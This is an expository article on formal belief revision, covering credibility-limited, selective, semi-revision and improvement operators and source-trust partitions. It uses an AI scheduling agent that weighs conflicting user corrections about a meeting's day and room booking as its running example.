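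One merging method measures how far each world is from each statement by counting how many atomic sentences would have to change truth value to make the statement true. The agent adds up each world's distances and keeps the worlds with the lowest total. Suppose Ana writes "Not Monday, and no room", Ben writes "Monday, and we have the room", and a third organizer, Cleo, writes "Not Monday, but we have the room."

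| World | Distance from Ana | Distance from Ben | Distance from Cleo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m and b | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| neither | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| m without b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| b without m | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The agent concludes that the meeting is not on Monday and that the room is booked, the majority view on each point. If it had instead revised its beliefs after each of the three messages in turn, it would have believed whoever wrote last. If the agent had heard only from Ana and Ben, and only about the day, the totals would have been equal and it would have had no opinion about the day.

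Merging gives poor results when the statements are not independent. If one user writes "It is not on Monday" and then "Sorry, it is Monday", merging treats the messages as a disagreement between two people and leaves the day open, although the user has corrected the first message. Merging also counts three colleagues who copied the date from the same email as three votes. A majority of guests can outvote the organizer unless the agent gives the organizer's statement more weight.

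Some messages, such as several corrections in one email, have no meaningful order and don't conflict. *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation* extends operators designed for one input at a time to handle several at once, so the agent doesn't have to invent an order for them.

### When recency is good evidence

Recency is a reason to favor a newer statement if the fact could have changed since the older one. The more often meetings are rescheduled, the more an agent should favor today's statement of a meeting time over last week's, because last week's is more likely to be out of date. If the fact cannot change, such as what the original invitation said, a statement's age is no reason to distrust it.

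Recency is also evidence if the later speaker is responding to the earlier statement. A user who replies "No, it's Tuesday" to the agent's answer has seen what they are contradicting, as has a user who corrects their own last message. Both conditions often hold when a user corrects an agent directly. They hold less often when the agent collects statements from forwarded emails, shared channels and other programs, since those statements may be made without knowledge of what anyone else has told it.

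The remark about the room can be settled the same way. If the user who said "It is not on Monday" adds a minute later that the room is booked, they presumably still think the meeting is not on Monday, so the agent should keep the correction, as it does under lexicographic revision. If the building's booking system reports the booking, the answer depends on whether the system automatically releases the room when a meeting moves. If it does, the booking is evidence that the meeting is still on Monday, provided the record is newer than the move. If the system never releases rooms, the booking is no evidence about the day.

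## Revision that can refuse a correction

Suppose the scheduling agent has learned that the building's software releases a room whenever the meeting booked there moves. The agent now considers it impossible that the room is booked without a Monday meeting. AGM revision can rank that possibility as the least plausible, but under the Success postulate the agent must still believe it if someone says it is true.

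Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility Limited Revision*, give the agent a way out. They add a set C of credible sentences and define a new operation, ∘, on top of an ordinary AGM revision:

K∘p = K\*p if p is in C, and K∘p = K otherwise.

The agent either revises in full or changes nothing.

Suppose "b without m" is the only incredible world for the scheduling agent. A sentence is credible if it is true in at least one of the other three worlds. The worlds have the ranks the agent started with.

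| The user writes | Credible world where it is true | What the agent then believes |
|---|---|---|
| "It is not on Monday" | Neither | Not Monday, room not booked |
| "It is not on Monday, and the room is booked" | None | Monday, room booked |

The agent rejects the entire second message, including the half that it would have accepted alone. Other operators can accept part of a message. Splitting the message in two does not help the user. After "It is not on Monday", the agent believes that the room is not booked. If the user then writes "The room is booked", the only credible world that fits is "m and b", so the agent goes back to believing that it is on Monday. Lexicographic revision kept the correction when all four worlds were available, but it cannot do so here.

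### The postulates that replace Success

The main replacement for Success is relative success:

Either p ∈ K∘p or K∘p = K.

An agent violates relative success if it responds to "It is not on Monday" by giving up its belief about the day without accepting the correction. The two-level operators in *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (Garapa, Fermé and Reis, 2023) respond this way to sentences of middling credibility. But relative success doesn't limit how many corrections an agent can refuse, since an agent that refuses every correction satisfies it. Any such limit has to come from conditions on C.

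Hansson and colleagues match each of several conditions on C with a postulate for ∘. Given a few background postulates, an operation satisfies the matching postulate exactly when some C that meets the condition produces that operation.

| Condition on C | In plain words | Matching postulate for ∘ |
|---|---|---|
| Single sentence closure | Whatever follows from a credible sentence is credible. | Strict improvement: if the agent accepts p when told p, it accepts any consequence of p when told that. |
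| Disjunctive completeness | If "p or q" is credible, so is p or q. | Disjunctive distribution: if the agent accepts "p or q" when told it, it would accept at least one of the two alone. |
| Negation completeness | Either p or ¬p is credible. | Disjunctive success: the agent would accept p or accept ¬p. |
| Element consistency | No contradiction is credible. | Strong consistency: K∘p is always consistent. |
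| Expansive credibility | Whatever is consistent with K is credible. | Vacuity: the agent simply adds any input that does not conflict with K. |

Element consistency is the easiest to defend, because it lets the agent ignore the self-contradictory message about Ana. Negation completeness is also plausible, because either p or ¬p has to be true, and an agent that would refuse both could not learn which one is true.

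Expansive credibility is more doubtful, because it allows the agent to refuse only sentences that it already believes to be false. An agent with no opinion about whether the company was sold this morning would have to believe the first person who said it was. Lotteries are a problem for disjunctive completeness. "One of these million tickets has won" is credible, yet an agent might reasonably refuse to believe, of any particular ticket, that it has won. Recent work rejects single sentence closure, even though it looks almost trivial, for reasons given below.

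The set C of credible sentences cannot contain everything that follows from its members taken together, because two sentences may each be credible when their conjunction is not. Hansson and colleagues give the example of a sentence and its negation. If "It is on Monday" and "It is not on Monday" are both credible, closing C in this way would make their conjunction credible, and with it every sentence in the language. The two sentences need not contradict each other, though. The scheduling agent finds "It is not on Monday" and "The room is booked" each credible, but not their conjunction.

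### Core beliefs and credible worlds

Listing every credible sentence is impractical, but a designer can specify C in two shorter ways. The designer can write down a set of core beliefs and have the agent refuse whatever contradicts them, or pick out a set of credible worlds and have the agent accept only what is true in at least one of them. The main theorem in *Credibility Limited Revision* is that these two methods produce the same operations. Requiring C to satisfy single sentence closure, disjunctive completeness and element consistency, and to be closed under logical equivalence, also produces those operations.

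Given a set of core beliefs, the credible worlds are those in which every core belief is true. An input is consistent with the core exactly when it is true in at least one of those worlds. Conversely, given the credible worlds, the core consists of every sentence that is true in all of them. In all three of the scheduling agent's credible worlds, if the room is booked, the meeting is on Monday (b → m). The agent's core is that sentence and its consequences.

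Recovering a core from C takes more work. A sentence is a core belief if its negation is not credible. We then need to prove that anything that follows from core beliefs is also a core belief. Suppose r follows from the core beliefs s and t, but ¬r is credible.

1. If r is false, then s or t must be false, so ¬r implies "¬s or ¬t".
2. By single sentence closure, "¬s or ¬t" is credible.
3. By disjunctive completeness, ¬s is credible or ¬t is credible.
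4. But s and t are core beliefs, so neither negation is credible.

The assumption therefore fails, and r belongs to the core. In practice, the theorem lets a designer check a rule by looking at the situations it excludes. For example, the rule "A booked room means a Monday meeting" prevents the agent from ever believing that a room is booked for a Wednesday meeting, which is easy to miss when reading the rule alone.

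So far, the agent need not believe its own core. Hansson and colleagues call the core endorsed if K contains it, and they prove that this is the case in which revision satisfies Vacuity. Their construction modifies screened revision, which David Makinson published in 1997. In screened revision, the agent has a set of potential core beliefs and refuses an input only if the input contradicts those it currently holds. For a single belief set, this amounts to an endorsed core, but the two approaches differ when beliefs change. Suppose "the team always meets on Mondays" is a potential core belief. The agent can accept a user's denial of it before coming to believe it, but refuses every denial afterwards, so whether the agent gets the schedule right may depend on who wrote to it first.

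The definition also allows an agent to end up believing something it treats as incredible. C determines whether the agent revises, but the underlying AGM revision determines what it then believes, and that revision ranks all the worlds, including the incredible ones. Suppose another agent also treats "b without m" as incredible but ranks it just ahead of "neither". It accepts "It is not on Monday", because "neither" is credible, and then moves to the most plausible world where that is true, which is "b without m". This agent refuses to believe that the meeting is not on Monday and the room is booked when someone says so, but comes to believe both when told only that the meeting is not on Monday. Garapa and colleagues describe a condition that prevents this: if a sentence is not credible, the agent must still believe its negation after revising by any credible sentence.

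Ranking only the credible worlds has the same effect. *Credibility-Limited Revision Operators in Propositional Logic* (Booth, Fermé and colleagues, 2012) does this for languages with finitely many atomic sentences. The agent moves to the most plausible credible world where the input is true, and if there is none, it keeps its current beliefs. In the motivating example, a listener believes Agathe when she says that she is having lunch with her father today, but doesn't believe Bruno when he says that he is having lunch with Queen Elizabeth II.

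Booth and colleagues characterize these operators by six postulates, none of which mentions credibility. Any agent that obeys the postulates still has a set of credible worlds, even if its designer never specified one. An engineer could find the scheduling agent's set by describing each of the four worlds to a fresh copy of the agent and seeing which descriptions it accepts.

Core beliefs are as entrenched as tautologies. Hansson and colleagues obtain the strictest of their operations by dropping the rule that only tautologies are maximally entrenched. Researchers have also extended the approach to belief bases, and *Credibility-limited Base Revision* characterizes twenty classes of operators for them.

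### The living dinosaur

Most of the AGM postulates can still hold without Success, but Subexpansion cannot. Under Subexpansion, revising by "p and q" yields every belief that comes from revising by p and then adding q, provided that q is consistent with the result of revising by p.

Hansson and colleagues show the problem with two claims about Australia. The first is that a living dinosaur has been found there. The second is that there is a living tree there of a species that existed at the time of the dinosaurs. The agent refuses the first claim and has no opinion about the second. It should presumably refuse the two together, since adding a tree does not make the dinosaur more credible. But Subexpansion forces it to accept them:

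1. The agent refuses the dinosaur, so its beliefs after hearing about it are still K.
2. K is consistent with the tree, so by Subexpansion the agent must believe in the tree after hearing "dinosaur and tree".
3. It did not believe in the tree before, so its beliefs have changed.
4. By relative success, beliefs change only when the agent accepts the input, so it now believes in the dinosaur.

By the same argument, a user could make the agent accept any absurd correction by adding new information to it. An agent that refuses "The meeting is on 30 February" would have to accept "The meeting is on 30 February, and Ana is chairing" if it did not know who was chairing.

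Guarded subexpansion fixes this by applying only if the agent accepts p. When an agent accepts every input, the guarded and unguarded versions are equivalent, so the guard does not weaken AGM revision. Booth and colleagues show that the companion postulate, superexpansion, needs no such guard. The drawback is that the agent learns nothing about who is chairing, though that part of the message may well be true.

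### Claims that need an explanation

Under single sentence closure, a claim that is credible together with an explanation is also credible by itself. This has an odd consequence for strange claims. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (Booth and Varzinczak, 2026) gives the example of somebody who says, "My five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles today." A listener may ignore this at first, but accept it on learning that the King visited a local school. Single sentence closure then requires the listener to accept the claim even without hearing about the visit. If the listener finds a lunch without a school visit incredible, they must also conclude that the King visited a school, although nobody mentioned one.

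Booth and Varzinczak avoid this by giving each world two ranks instead of one. To revise by p, the agent finds the lowest upper rank among the worlds where p is true, and keeps those whose lower rank does not exceed it. Suppose the agent believes that a client meeting is not on Sunday, and has these ranks:

| World | Lower rank | Upper rank |
|---|---|---|
| Not Sunday, whatever the client's working week | 0 | 1 |
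| Sunday, and the client works on Sundays | 2 | 3 |
| Sunday, and the client does not work on Sundays | 3 | 1 |

The lowest upper rank among the two Sunday worlds is 1, but both have lower ranks above 1. If a user writes "The meeting is on Sunday", accepting the message would therefore leave the agent with no worlds and make its beliefs inconsistent. Booth and Varzinczak call such an input destabilising, and in the version of their theory that can refuse inputs, the agent ignores it. If the user writes "The meeting is on Sunday, the client works Sundays", only the second row fits. Its lower rank of 2 is below its upper rank of 3, so the agent accepts the message.

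The refusal depends on the last row, where the lower rank is above the upper one. If no world has its ranks reversed, the ordering is an interval order. The world with the lowest upper rank then always survives, so no consistent input is destabilising and the agent accepts them all. Booth and Varzinczak use the more general biorders, which allow reversed ranks.

Instead of single sentence closure, they require only that if two sentences are credible, so is their disjunction. So if "Sunday" is incredible on its own but credible with an explanation, then "Sunday" with a denial of that explanation must be incredible, which seems right.

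*Context-Based Belief Revision* (Schwind, 2025) had already dropped single sentence closure so that added context can make a claim acceptable. Booth and Varzinczak object to another of Schwind's principles, which says that if adding a detail to a credible sentence makes it incredible, no further detail can make it credible again. In their example, Bob claims he had lunch with the prime minister, which is credible once we hear that the prime minister visited Bob's institute. If Bob adds that they also had dinner, the story becomes incredible again. But it should regain credibility if Bob explains that they made dinner plans over lunch.

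This suits corrections better than an all-or-nothing core, because a user whose correction fails can try again with a reason. It also treats a claim given without a reason more cautiously. If an agent supplies its own explanation for a Sunday meeting, it forms a belief about the client's working week from what may have been a typing error.

### Agents with inconsistent beliefs

Strong consistency requires K∘p to be consistent after every input. That is reasonable if the agent's beliefs are consistent to begin with, but an agent that collects notes from many people may start with inconsistent beliefs. Sauerwald (2024), in *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces*, proves that if even one of an agent's possible states has inconsistent beliefs, no operator can satisfy all six of Booth and colleagues' postulates. Suppose an agent in that state hears a contradiction. By relative success,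 it must either believe the contradiction or keep its current beliefs, and its beliefs are inconsistent either way.

Contradictory inputs cause a second difficulty. An AGM agent believes a contradiction when it hears one, so it violates strong consistency. AGM revision therefore does not count as credibility-limited revision, although it should be the special case in which every sentence is credible.

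Sauerwald shows that deleting strong consistency would be too permissive, because an agent with consistent beliefs could become inconsistent after a consistent input. Sauerwald therefore replaces it with two weaker postulates. Under the first, the result of a revision may be inconsistent only if the old beliefs or the input were. Under the second, if revising by a sentence gives a consistent result, revising by anything that follows from that sentence must also give one. The extended class includes every AGM operator and every operator that satisfied the original postulates.

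The extended postulates allow an inconsistent agent to have no credible worlds, in which case its beliefs stay inconsistent whatever anyone tells it. For an agent that takes corrections, it would be sensible to require that any consistent correction can make its beliefs consistent.

### When a core belief is false

The hardest case for refusing corrections is a wrong core belief. Suppose the designer misread the manual, and the building's software never releases rooms. The meeting is in fact on Wednesday and its room is booked, so the agent considers the true world incredible.

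| The user writes | What the agent then believes | Its mistake |
|---|---|---|
| "It is not on Monday" | Not Monday, room not booked | The room |
| "It is not on Monday, and the room is booked" | Monday, room booked | The day |
| "It is not on Monday", then "The room is booked" | Monday, room booked | The day |

The agent is wrong every time, even though everything the user writes is true. If the user denies that a booked room means a Monday meeting, the agent refuses that correction too, because in classical logic the denial of b → m is equivalent to "the room is booked and the meeting is not on Monday". With the loophole closed, every belief set that the agent can reach contains b → m. The number of people who contradict the rule and how much they know make no difference, since the operation takes only K and p as inputs.

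The first row is arguably the worst because the agent accepts the correction and appears to have learned, but uses the false rule to reach a new false belief about the room, and might then book a second room. In the other two rows, the agent is visibly wrong about the day, so somebody will complain.

A defender can reply that b → m should never have been in the core. Some beliefs deserve this protection, such as the belief that February never has thirty days. If designers protect only beliefs of that kind, false core beliefs will be rare.

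But a core that small stops very few bad corrections. In four of the cases that were problems for the Success postulate (the slip, the joke, the user looking at the wrong week, and the impostor), the message was "It is not on Monday". No sensible core excludes that message, so the agent would believe it in all four cases. A larger core would stop more false corrections, but it would also make more of the agent's own errors permanent. Refusal based on content alone works well against absurd claims, but the agent needs to consider who is speaking to catch plausible false ones, and C does not represent the speaker.

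### Who sets the core, and whether it may change

Hansson and colleagues define their operation for one belief set and take the core as given. An agent that receives many corrections needs a rule for what happens to its core after each one.

Booth and colleagues adapt the Darwiche–Pearl postulates to credibility-limited revision and find that the set of credible worlds can then only grow. This helps with corrections because the worlds that fit the agent's old beliefs stay credible, so a user who writes "It is not on Monday" can always take it back. The disadvantage is that if the agent ever wrongly comes to regard something as possible, such as a 30 February, it cannot go back to ruling it out.

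The set of credible worlds never changes under one operator and expands under another. Under the second, each input adds the worlds that make it true and differ from some credible world in at most one atomic sentence. These new worlds start at the bottom of the ranking. For the scheduling agent, "b without m" differs from the credible world "neither" only in whether the room is booked, so it becomes credible once the user has written "It is not on Monday". The agent will then accept "It is not on Monday, and the room is booked".

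Even a refused message has this effect, so an agent using this operator would refuse the combined message the first time and accept it the second. No core belief would last long, whether true or false, because the operator measures how similar two worlds are, not how good the evidence is. An impostor could overturn any core belief through a series of small enough steps.

The set of acceptable inputs can also shrink. Sauerwald, Kern-Isberner and Beierle (2021), in *On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope*, describe an agent that believes that Karl, a camel, has one or two humps. The agent is open-minded at first and accepts that Karl has two, but it may then plausibly refuse to believe that he has none. They call this rule "denial of contrary", meaning that after accepting a sentence, the agent refuses anything that contradicts it. This is a bad rule for corrections,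 though it may suit an investigator who has settled a question. If a user said "It is not on Monday" by mistake and the agent accepted it, the agent would refuse "Sorry, it is Monday", and the user could never correct the mistake.

Their "change of mind" rule goes to the other extreme by requiring an agent that refuses a sentence to be ready to accept it next time. They also study agents whose admissible worlds stay the same in every state, which brings back the problem of the false core belief.

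Another possibility is to separate changes to the core from ordinary corrections. Booth and colleagues mention a 2005 construction by Booth in which a special operation revises the credible beliefs. In an AI agent, messages from users would then change K, while only people with the right access could change the core. The core would protect very little if every user had that access, but if only the designer had it, users who know that the room is booked on Wednesday would have to wait for the designer to fix the rule. An agent that refuses a correction should therefore at least tell the user which core belief the correction contradicts, so that the user knows what to report.

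## Accepting part of a correction, or accepting it after repetition

A user tells the scheduling agent, "It is not on Monday, and the room is booked." If the agent uses credibility-limited revision and treats a booked room as proof of a Monday meeting, it rejects the whole message. People usually accept the part they find credible. A parent whose daughter says that a dinosaur broke her grandmother's vase will probably believe that the vase is broken, but not that a dinosaur broke it.

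Fermé and Hansson (1999), in *Selective revision*, let an agent do the same:

K∘p = K\*f(p)

The function f turns the input p into a sentence that the agent is willing to accept, and the agent then revises by that sentence in the ordinary way. Typically p implies f(p), so f can weaken what the user said but cannot add to it. The result is AGM revision if f returns p itself, and no change in belief if f returns a tautology. Credibility-limited revision is the special case in which f always returns either p or a tautology.

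Selective revision works well when the parts of a message are mostly unrelated. An agent told "The meeting is on 30 February, and Ana is chairing" can accept that Ana is chairing without accepting the date.

### When the parts are connected

The message about the day and the room is harder to handle. If f keeps only "It is not on Monday", the agent still concludes that the room is not booked, although the user has just said that it is.

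The agent can defend this. By its own rule, a booked room means a Monday meeting, so at least one of the user's two claims must be wrong. If the agent trusts the user about the day, it has to reject the claim about the room. But f could equally have kept "The room is booked", which the agent already believed, and the agent's beliefs would not have changed. The definition doesn't favor either choice. The user's two claims together are also evidence against the rule, and f discards that evidence before the agent can consider it.

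The inference therefore seems acceptable only if the agent has reason to think the user knows more about the day than about the room. Even then, it should tell the user which half of the correction it rejected.

A cautious agent might prefer to believe that the meeting is not on Monday and have no opinion about the room. No choice of f gives that result with the ranks used so far, because revision keeps worlds from a single rank, and "neither" is at rank 1 while "b without m" is at rank 2.

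It is also unclear what counts as a part of a message. "The room is booked, and you're not right about both" is logically equivalent to what the user wrote, but it splits into different clauses. An agent that judges each clause separately and keeps the credible ones may respond differently to the two versions, which would violate the Extensionality postulate.

*Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (2026) extends the idea to update, where the agent can accept a different part of the message in each world it considers possible. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the building's software releases rooms, and the user writes, "I moved it off Monday and kept the room." The agent can accept both halves in a world where the software leaves bookings alone, but only the move in a world where it releases rooms. It then believes that the meeting is not on Monday and has no opinion about the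 room. Earlier operators treated the message as a whole, so in a world where the software releases rooms, they had to leave the meeting on Monday, carry out both halves anyway, or rule that world out.

### A middle grade of credibility

Garapa, in *Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions*, sorts inputs into three grades:

| Grade of p | New beliefs |
|---|---|
| High | K\*p |
| Middle | (K\*p) ∩ K |
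| Not credible | K |

In the middle case, the agent keeps only the old beliefs it would still hold if it accepted the input. This has the same result as contracting by ¬p. If "It is not on Monday" has the middle grade, the scheduling agent stops believing that the meeting is on Monday but does not start believing that it isn't. Garapa explains that such an input is not credible enough to believe but creates enough doubt for the agent to drop whatever beliefs contradict it. *Credible Information, Allowable Information and Belief Revision* (2019) treats what it calls "allowable" information the same way.

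The middle grade suits a correction that deserves to be taken seriously but may be wrong. Suppose a colleague who sometimes attends the meeting writes, "I'm fairly sure it's not on Monday." If the agent ignores the message, it may keep sending people to the meeting on the wrong day. If it believes the message, it may tell people that Monday is free and treat the room as unbooked. Under the middle grade, it does neither and can ask the organizer whether the meeting is on Monday.

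If the organizer then confirms that the meeting is on Monday, the agent also regains its belief in the room booking, because a version of the Recovery postulate holds here. The agent doubted the booking only because it doubted the day, so this is a good result, unlike the one Recovery gave when the invitation turned out to be only a draft.

A designer doesn't have to grade every sentence separately. Garapa and colleagues use two nested systems of spheres, which amounts to drawing two lines across the plausibility ordering. Suppose the inner line comes after rank 1 and the outer line after rank 2. "It is not on Monday" is then highly credible, and "It is not on Monday, and the room is booked" has the middle grade. The agent's responses to the longer message can now be compared:

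| Response | Is the meeting on Monday? | Is the room booked? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse it | Yes | Yes |
| Keep only "not Monday" | No | No |
| Treat it as middle grade | No opinion | Yes |
| Accept it in full | No | Yes |

The middle grade does better than selective revision here because the agent ends up with no belief that contradicts the user. The agent can use the middle grade only if it treats "a booked room means a Monday meeting" as a strong expectation rather than a core belief.

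The weakness of the middle grade is that repeated messages have no cumulative effect. Once the agent has no opinion about the day, another middle-grade message saying "It is not on Monday" changes nothing, and neither does one saying "It is on Monday." If the grades stay fixed, people of middling credibility can make the agent drop a belief but cannot make it adopt a new one.

### Semi-revision

All of these methods grade the input before the agent revises. Semi-revision, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes for belief bases, lets the input compete with the old beliefs instead. The agent adds p to its base A and then restores consistency by removing whatever it values least, which may be p:

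A?p = (A ∪ {p})!

The exclamation mark stands for consolidation, which means removing enough sentences from an inconsistent base to make it consistent. Suppose the agent's base is {m, b} and the user writes, "It is not on Monday." Adding ¬m gives {m, b, ¬m}, which has two largest consistent subsets, {m, b} and {b, ¬m}. The agent refuses the correction if it prefers the first subset and accepts it if it prefers the second. If it values them equally, it keeps only what they share, {b}, and has no opinion about the day, which is an outcome between refusal and acceptance that needs no separate definition.

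The rule about rooms can also lose. Suppose the base is {m, b, b → m}, and the agent stores the two halves of the user's longer message as separate sentences. The base already contains b, so only ¬m is new. There are now three ways to restore consistency:

| The agent keeps | It gives up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| m, b, b → m | The correction | Monday, room booked |
| ¬m, b | Monday and the rule | Not Monday, room booked |
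| ¬m, b → m | Monday and the booking | Not Monday, room not booked |

If the rule is false, the second row is the right response, and a core belief would have prevented it. Semi-revision also avoids the need for a filter that has to work out part of the revision before deciding whether to allow it. However, the user's confirmation that the room is booked doesn't change the set, because a set cannot contain the same sentence twice, and a refused correction doesn't change it either.

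This method needs a belief base, because consolidation cannot recover any distinctions from the one inconsistent belief set.

### What each repetition does

A message that an agent refuses can still count toward later acceptance if it changes the agent's plausibility ordering, even when the agent's beliefs stay the same. *Improvement Operators* (Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2008) replaces Success with the weaker requirement that the agent believe the input after receiving it some finite number of times. Ordinary revision is the case where one message is always enough.

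Their rule for reordering the worlds is simple. Number the ranks without gaps, add 1 to the rank of every world where the input is false, and renumber to close any gaps. These are the scheduling agent's ranks as it hears "It is not on Monday" again and again:

| World | Start | After one message | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m and b (Monday, room booked) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| neither (not Monday, room not booked) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
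| m without b (Monday, room not booked) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| b without m (not Monday, room booked) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After one message the agent has no opinion about the day, as if it had contracted by m, and after a second it believes the correction. Under improvement, an agent that believes a sentence always passes through having no opinion about it before believing its negation.

The third message doesn't change the agent's beliefs, but it changes how the agent would revise them later. If the agent later comes to believe that the room is booked, it will have no opinion about the day after two corrections, but will still believe "not Monday" after three. The third message produces the same ranks that lexicographic revision would have produced from a single message, and a fourth changes nothing. Konieczny and Pino Pérez prove that enough repetition always leads to this result.

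A correction needs more messages when the old belief is more entrenched. If the most plausible world that fits the correction is at rank k, the agent has no opinion after k messages and believes the correction after k + 1. The scheduling agent's belief in Monday has an entrenchment of 1, so two messages are enough.

Improvement also gives a sensible result when Ana and Ben, the two organizers, disagree about the day without having read each other's messages. If the agent starts with no opinion, Ana's message makes it believe "not Monday" and Ben's then returns it to no opinion, whereas under the earlier operators it ended up believing Ben. Schwind and Konieczny (2020) say in *Non-Prioritized Iterated Revision* that applications need operators of this general kind when an input's recency is unrelated to its reliability.

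The same ability to make worlds equally plausible again has a long-term benefit. According to Konieczny and Pino Pérez, an agent with finitely many worlds that keeps using the earlier operators eventually either forgets everything but the latest input whenever that input contradicts its beliefs, or has an opinion on every question after every revision. With improvement operators, the agent can get from any plausibility ordering to any other through some sequence of inputs.

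But for an ordinary correction, improvement is too slow. An organizer who says once that the meeting is not on Monday should not have to say it again. Retractions are slow too. After hearing the correction three times, the agent needs to hear "It is on Monday" three times before it believes that again, even if the organizer's first apology made clear that all three corrections were mistakes. Every message counts for one rank, whether it is a passing remark or a careful statement.

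### Refusing now and accepting later

*Credibility-Limited Improvement Operators*, by Booth, Fermé and colleagues, uses gradual acceptance through repetition only for inputs the agent would otherwise refuse. The agent believes a credible input at once. An input that is not credible doesn't change the agent's beliefs but becomes more plausible, and with enough repetition it becomes credible. In their example, an amateur painter who thinks a new painting is poor shows it to several people, who all praise it. The painter's opinion doesn't change at first, but after a while the painter admits that the painting might be good. After that, one more compliment is enough to convince the painter that it is good.

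This gives the scheduling agent a way out of a false core belief. Incredible worlds must rank below all the credible ones, so "b without m" now starts at rank 3. The user writes, "It is not on Monday, and the room is booked", and then sends the same message again:

| World | Start | After one message | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| m and b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| neither | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| m without b | 2 | 2 | 3 |
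| b without m | 3, not credible | 2, credible | 0 |

The agent refuses the first message and fully believes the second. Under plain improvement, it would have needed four messages to believe the claim. The agent needs more messages when a claim is further beyond the limit of credibility. In another of the paper's examples, a citizen who doubts that demonstrations can bring freedom or democracy hears of successes in three countries. The first report makes the claim more plausible, the second makes it credible, and the citizen believes it only after the third.

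Sauerwald and colleagues define an operator's scope as the set of sentences that the agent would believe if it heard them now. Whether repetition can work depends on how a refusal changes this scope. One of their postulates, failure reticence, states that refusing a sentence never adds anything to the scope. An agent that satisfies this postulate will keep refusing a message it has refused once, however often the message is repeated. So an agent that ever refuses anything cannot both satisfy failure reticence and guarantee that repetition will eventually succeed.

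Two of their other postulates suit corrections better. Under failure conservatism, a refusal never shrinks the scope, so a failed correction cannot make the agent more stubborn. Under success conservatism, accepting an input never shrinks the scope either. So an agent that believed "It is on Monday" and then accepted a correction must still be able to accept "Sorry, it is Monday".

Their operators also let an agent hold a belief that it would not accept from anyone. For example, an agent that has imported an appointment on 30 February from a faulty calendar can accept a user's correction to 28 February and then refuse to change the date back.

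### Repetition without new evidence

With improvement operators, no mistaken belief has to be permanent, because the agent eventually accepts any consistent sentence that is repeated enough times. But this includes false sentences. If the agent's belief in Monday had an entrenchment of 5, plain improvement would keep the belief through five false messages and drop it after the sixth, and an impostor who wants the room could send all six in a minute.

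Booth and colleagues have independent sources in mind. The painter consults different people, and the citizen hears about different countries. But their operators take only the sentence as input, so one user who writes it three times has the same effect as three users who each write it once.

Counting repetitions may even favor false corrections, because a user who is right may mention the mistake once and move on, while someone who would gain from the agent believing something false has a reason to keep repeating it.

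Ignoring all repetition from the same person would go too far, because a user who insists after hearing the agent's objection has at least considered it. A reasonable compromise would be to count a repeated correction again only if it comes from an independent source or gives a new reason. The user who knows that the room is booked for Wednesday could forward the booking record or ask a colleague to confirm the booking. This is more work than sending the same message twice, but much harder for an impostor to imitate. To apply this rule, the agent has to remember who sent each message and what reasons they gave.

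## When the source's credibility should block its correction

Credibility-limited revision classifies sentences as credible or incredible regardless of who wrote them. People also judge the speaker's credibility on each subject. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) summarizes research in which even children expect a specialist's knowledge to be limited to the specialty. The scheduling agent has similar grounds to believe the organizer about the day of a meeting and the building manager about its room, but not the other way round.

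### What a source can tell apart

Booth and Hunter (2018), in *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision*, describe a doctor who tells a patient that he has a throat infection, and adds that the jewel in his necklace is not a diamond. The patient should believe the diagnosis and ignore the remark about the jewel. To get this result, Booth and Hunter give each source a partition, which divides the possible worlds into cells so that every world is in exactly one cell. The agent trusts the source to know which cell contains the actual world, but not to tell apart the worlds within a cell. When the source reports p, the agent does the following:

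1. It finds the worlds in which p is true.
2. It adds every world that shares a cell with one of them.
3. It keeps the most plausible worlds in this wider set.

This is a form of selective revision in which the partition determines how far to weaken the report.

Suppose the user organizes the meeting but cannot see the room bookings. One cell then contains the two worlds where the meeting is on Monday, and the other contains the two where it is on another day. The agent has its original ranks, with "m and b" at 0, "neither" at 1 and the other two worlds at 2.

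| The user writes | Worlds after widening | What the agent then believes |
|---|---|---|
| "It is not on Monday" | Neither; b without m | Not Monday, room not booked |
| "The room is not booked" | All four | Monday, room booked |
| "It is not on Monday, and the room is booked" | Neither; b without m | Not Monday, room not booked |

The agent believes the user about the day and ignores what the user says about the room. The longest message produces the same result as selective revision did when it kept only "It is not on Monday", but the partition now gives the agent a reason to keep that half.

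*Belief Revision and Trust* (Hunter, 2014) shows how to combine reports from several people. The agent widens each report according to its source's partition and keeps only the worlds that fit every widened report. If the organizer says the meeting is not on Monday and the building manager, who knows only about rooms, says the room is booked, the only world left is "b without m", so the agent believes both. If the agent trusts two people on the same subject and they contradict each other, there may be no world left. Hunter therefore also measures how strongly the agent trusts each source to tell two worlds apart, so that the more trusted source prevails.

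The agent believes everything the source reports if every world has its own cell, as in AGM revision, while the source's reports have no effect if all the worlds share one cell. An agent that suspects an impostor should use the single cell, but it needs some other way to detect the impostor. The partition represents what the agent thinks the source knows, so if an impostor takes over the organizer's account, the agent will still apply the organizer's partition.

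Booth and Hunter also let the agent refuse claims it has no opinion about. They see no reason to believe an untrusted source just because its claim is consistent with what the agent already believes.

### What the representation result shows

Booth and Hunter prove that an operation satisfies nine particular postulates exactly when it can be built from some AGM revision and some partition for each belief set. The postulates mention neither trust nor partitions. One of them, proxy success, replaces Success. It requires the report to have some consequence that the agent believes afterwards and that would have changed the agent's beliefs in the same way if the source had reported it instead. "It is not on Monday" is such a consequence of the organizer's longest message.

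The proof also shows how to find the partition of an agent whose designer never specified one. Two worlds share a cell if the agent ends up with the same beliefs when the source fully describes either one. A tester could use the organizer's account to send each of the four descriptions to a fresh copy of the scheduling agent. Two copies would end up believing "m and b" and two "neither", which reveals the two cells. The theorem does not guarantee that the partition is accurate, since an agent that wrongly treats the organizer as an expert on rooms also satisfies the postulates.

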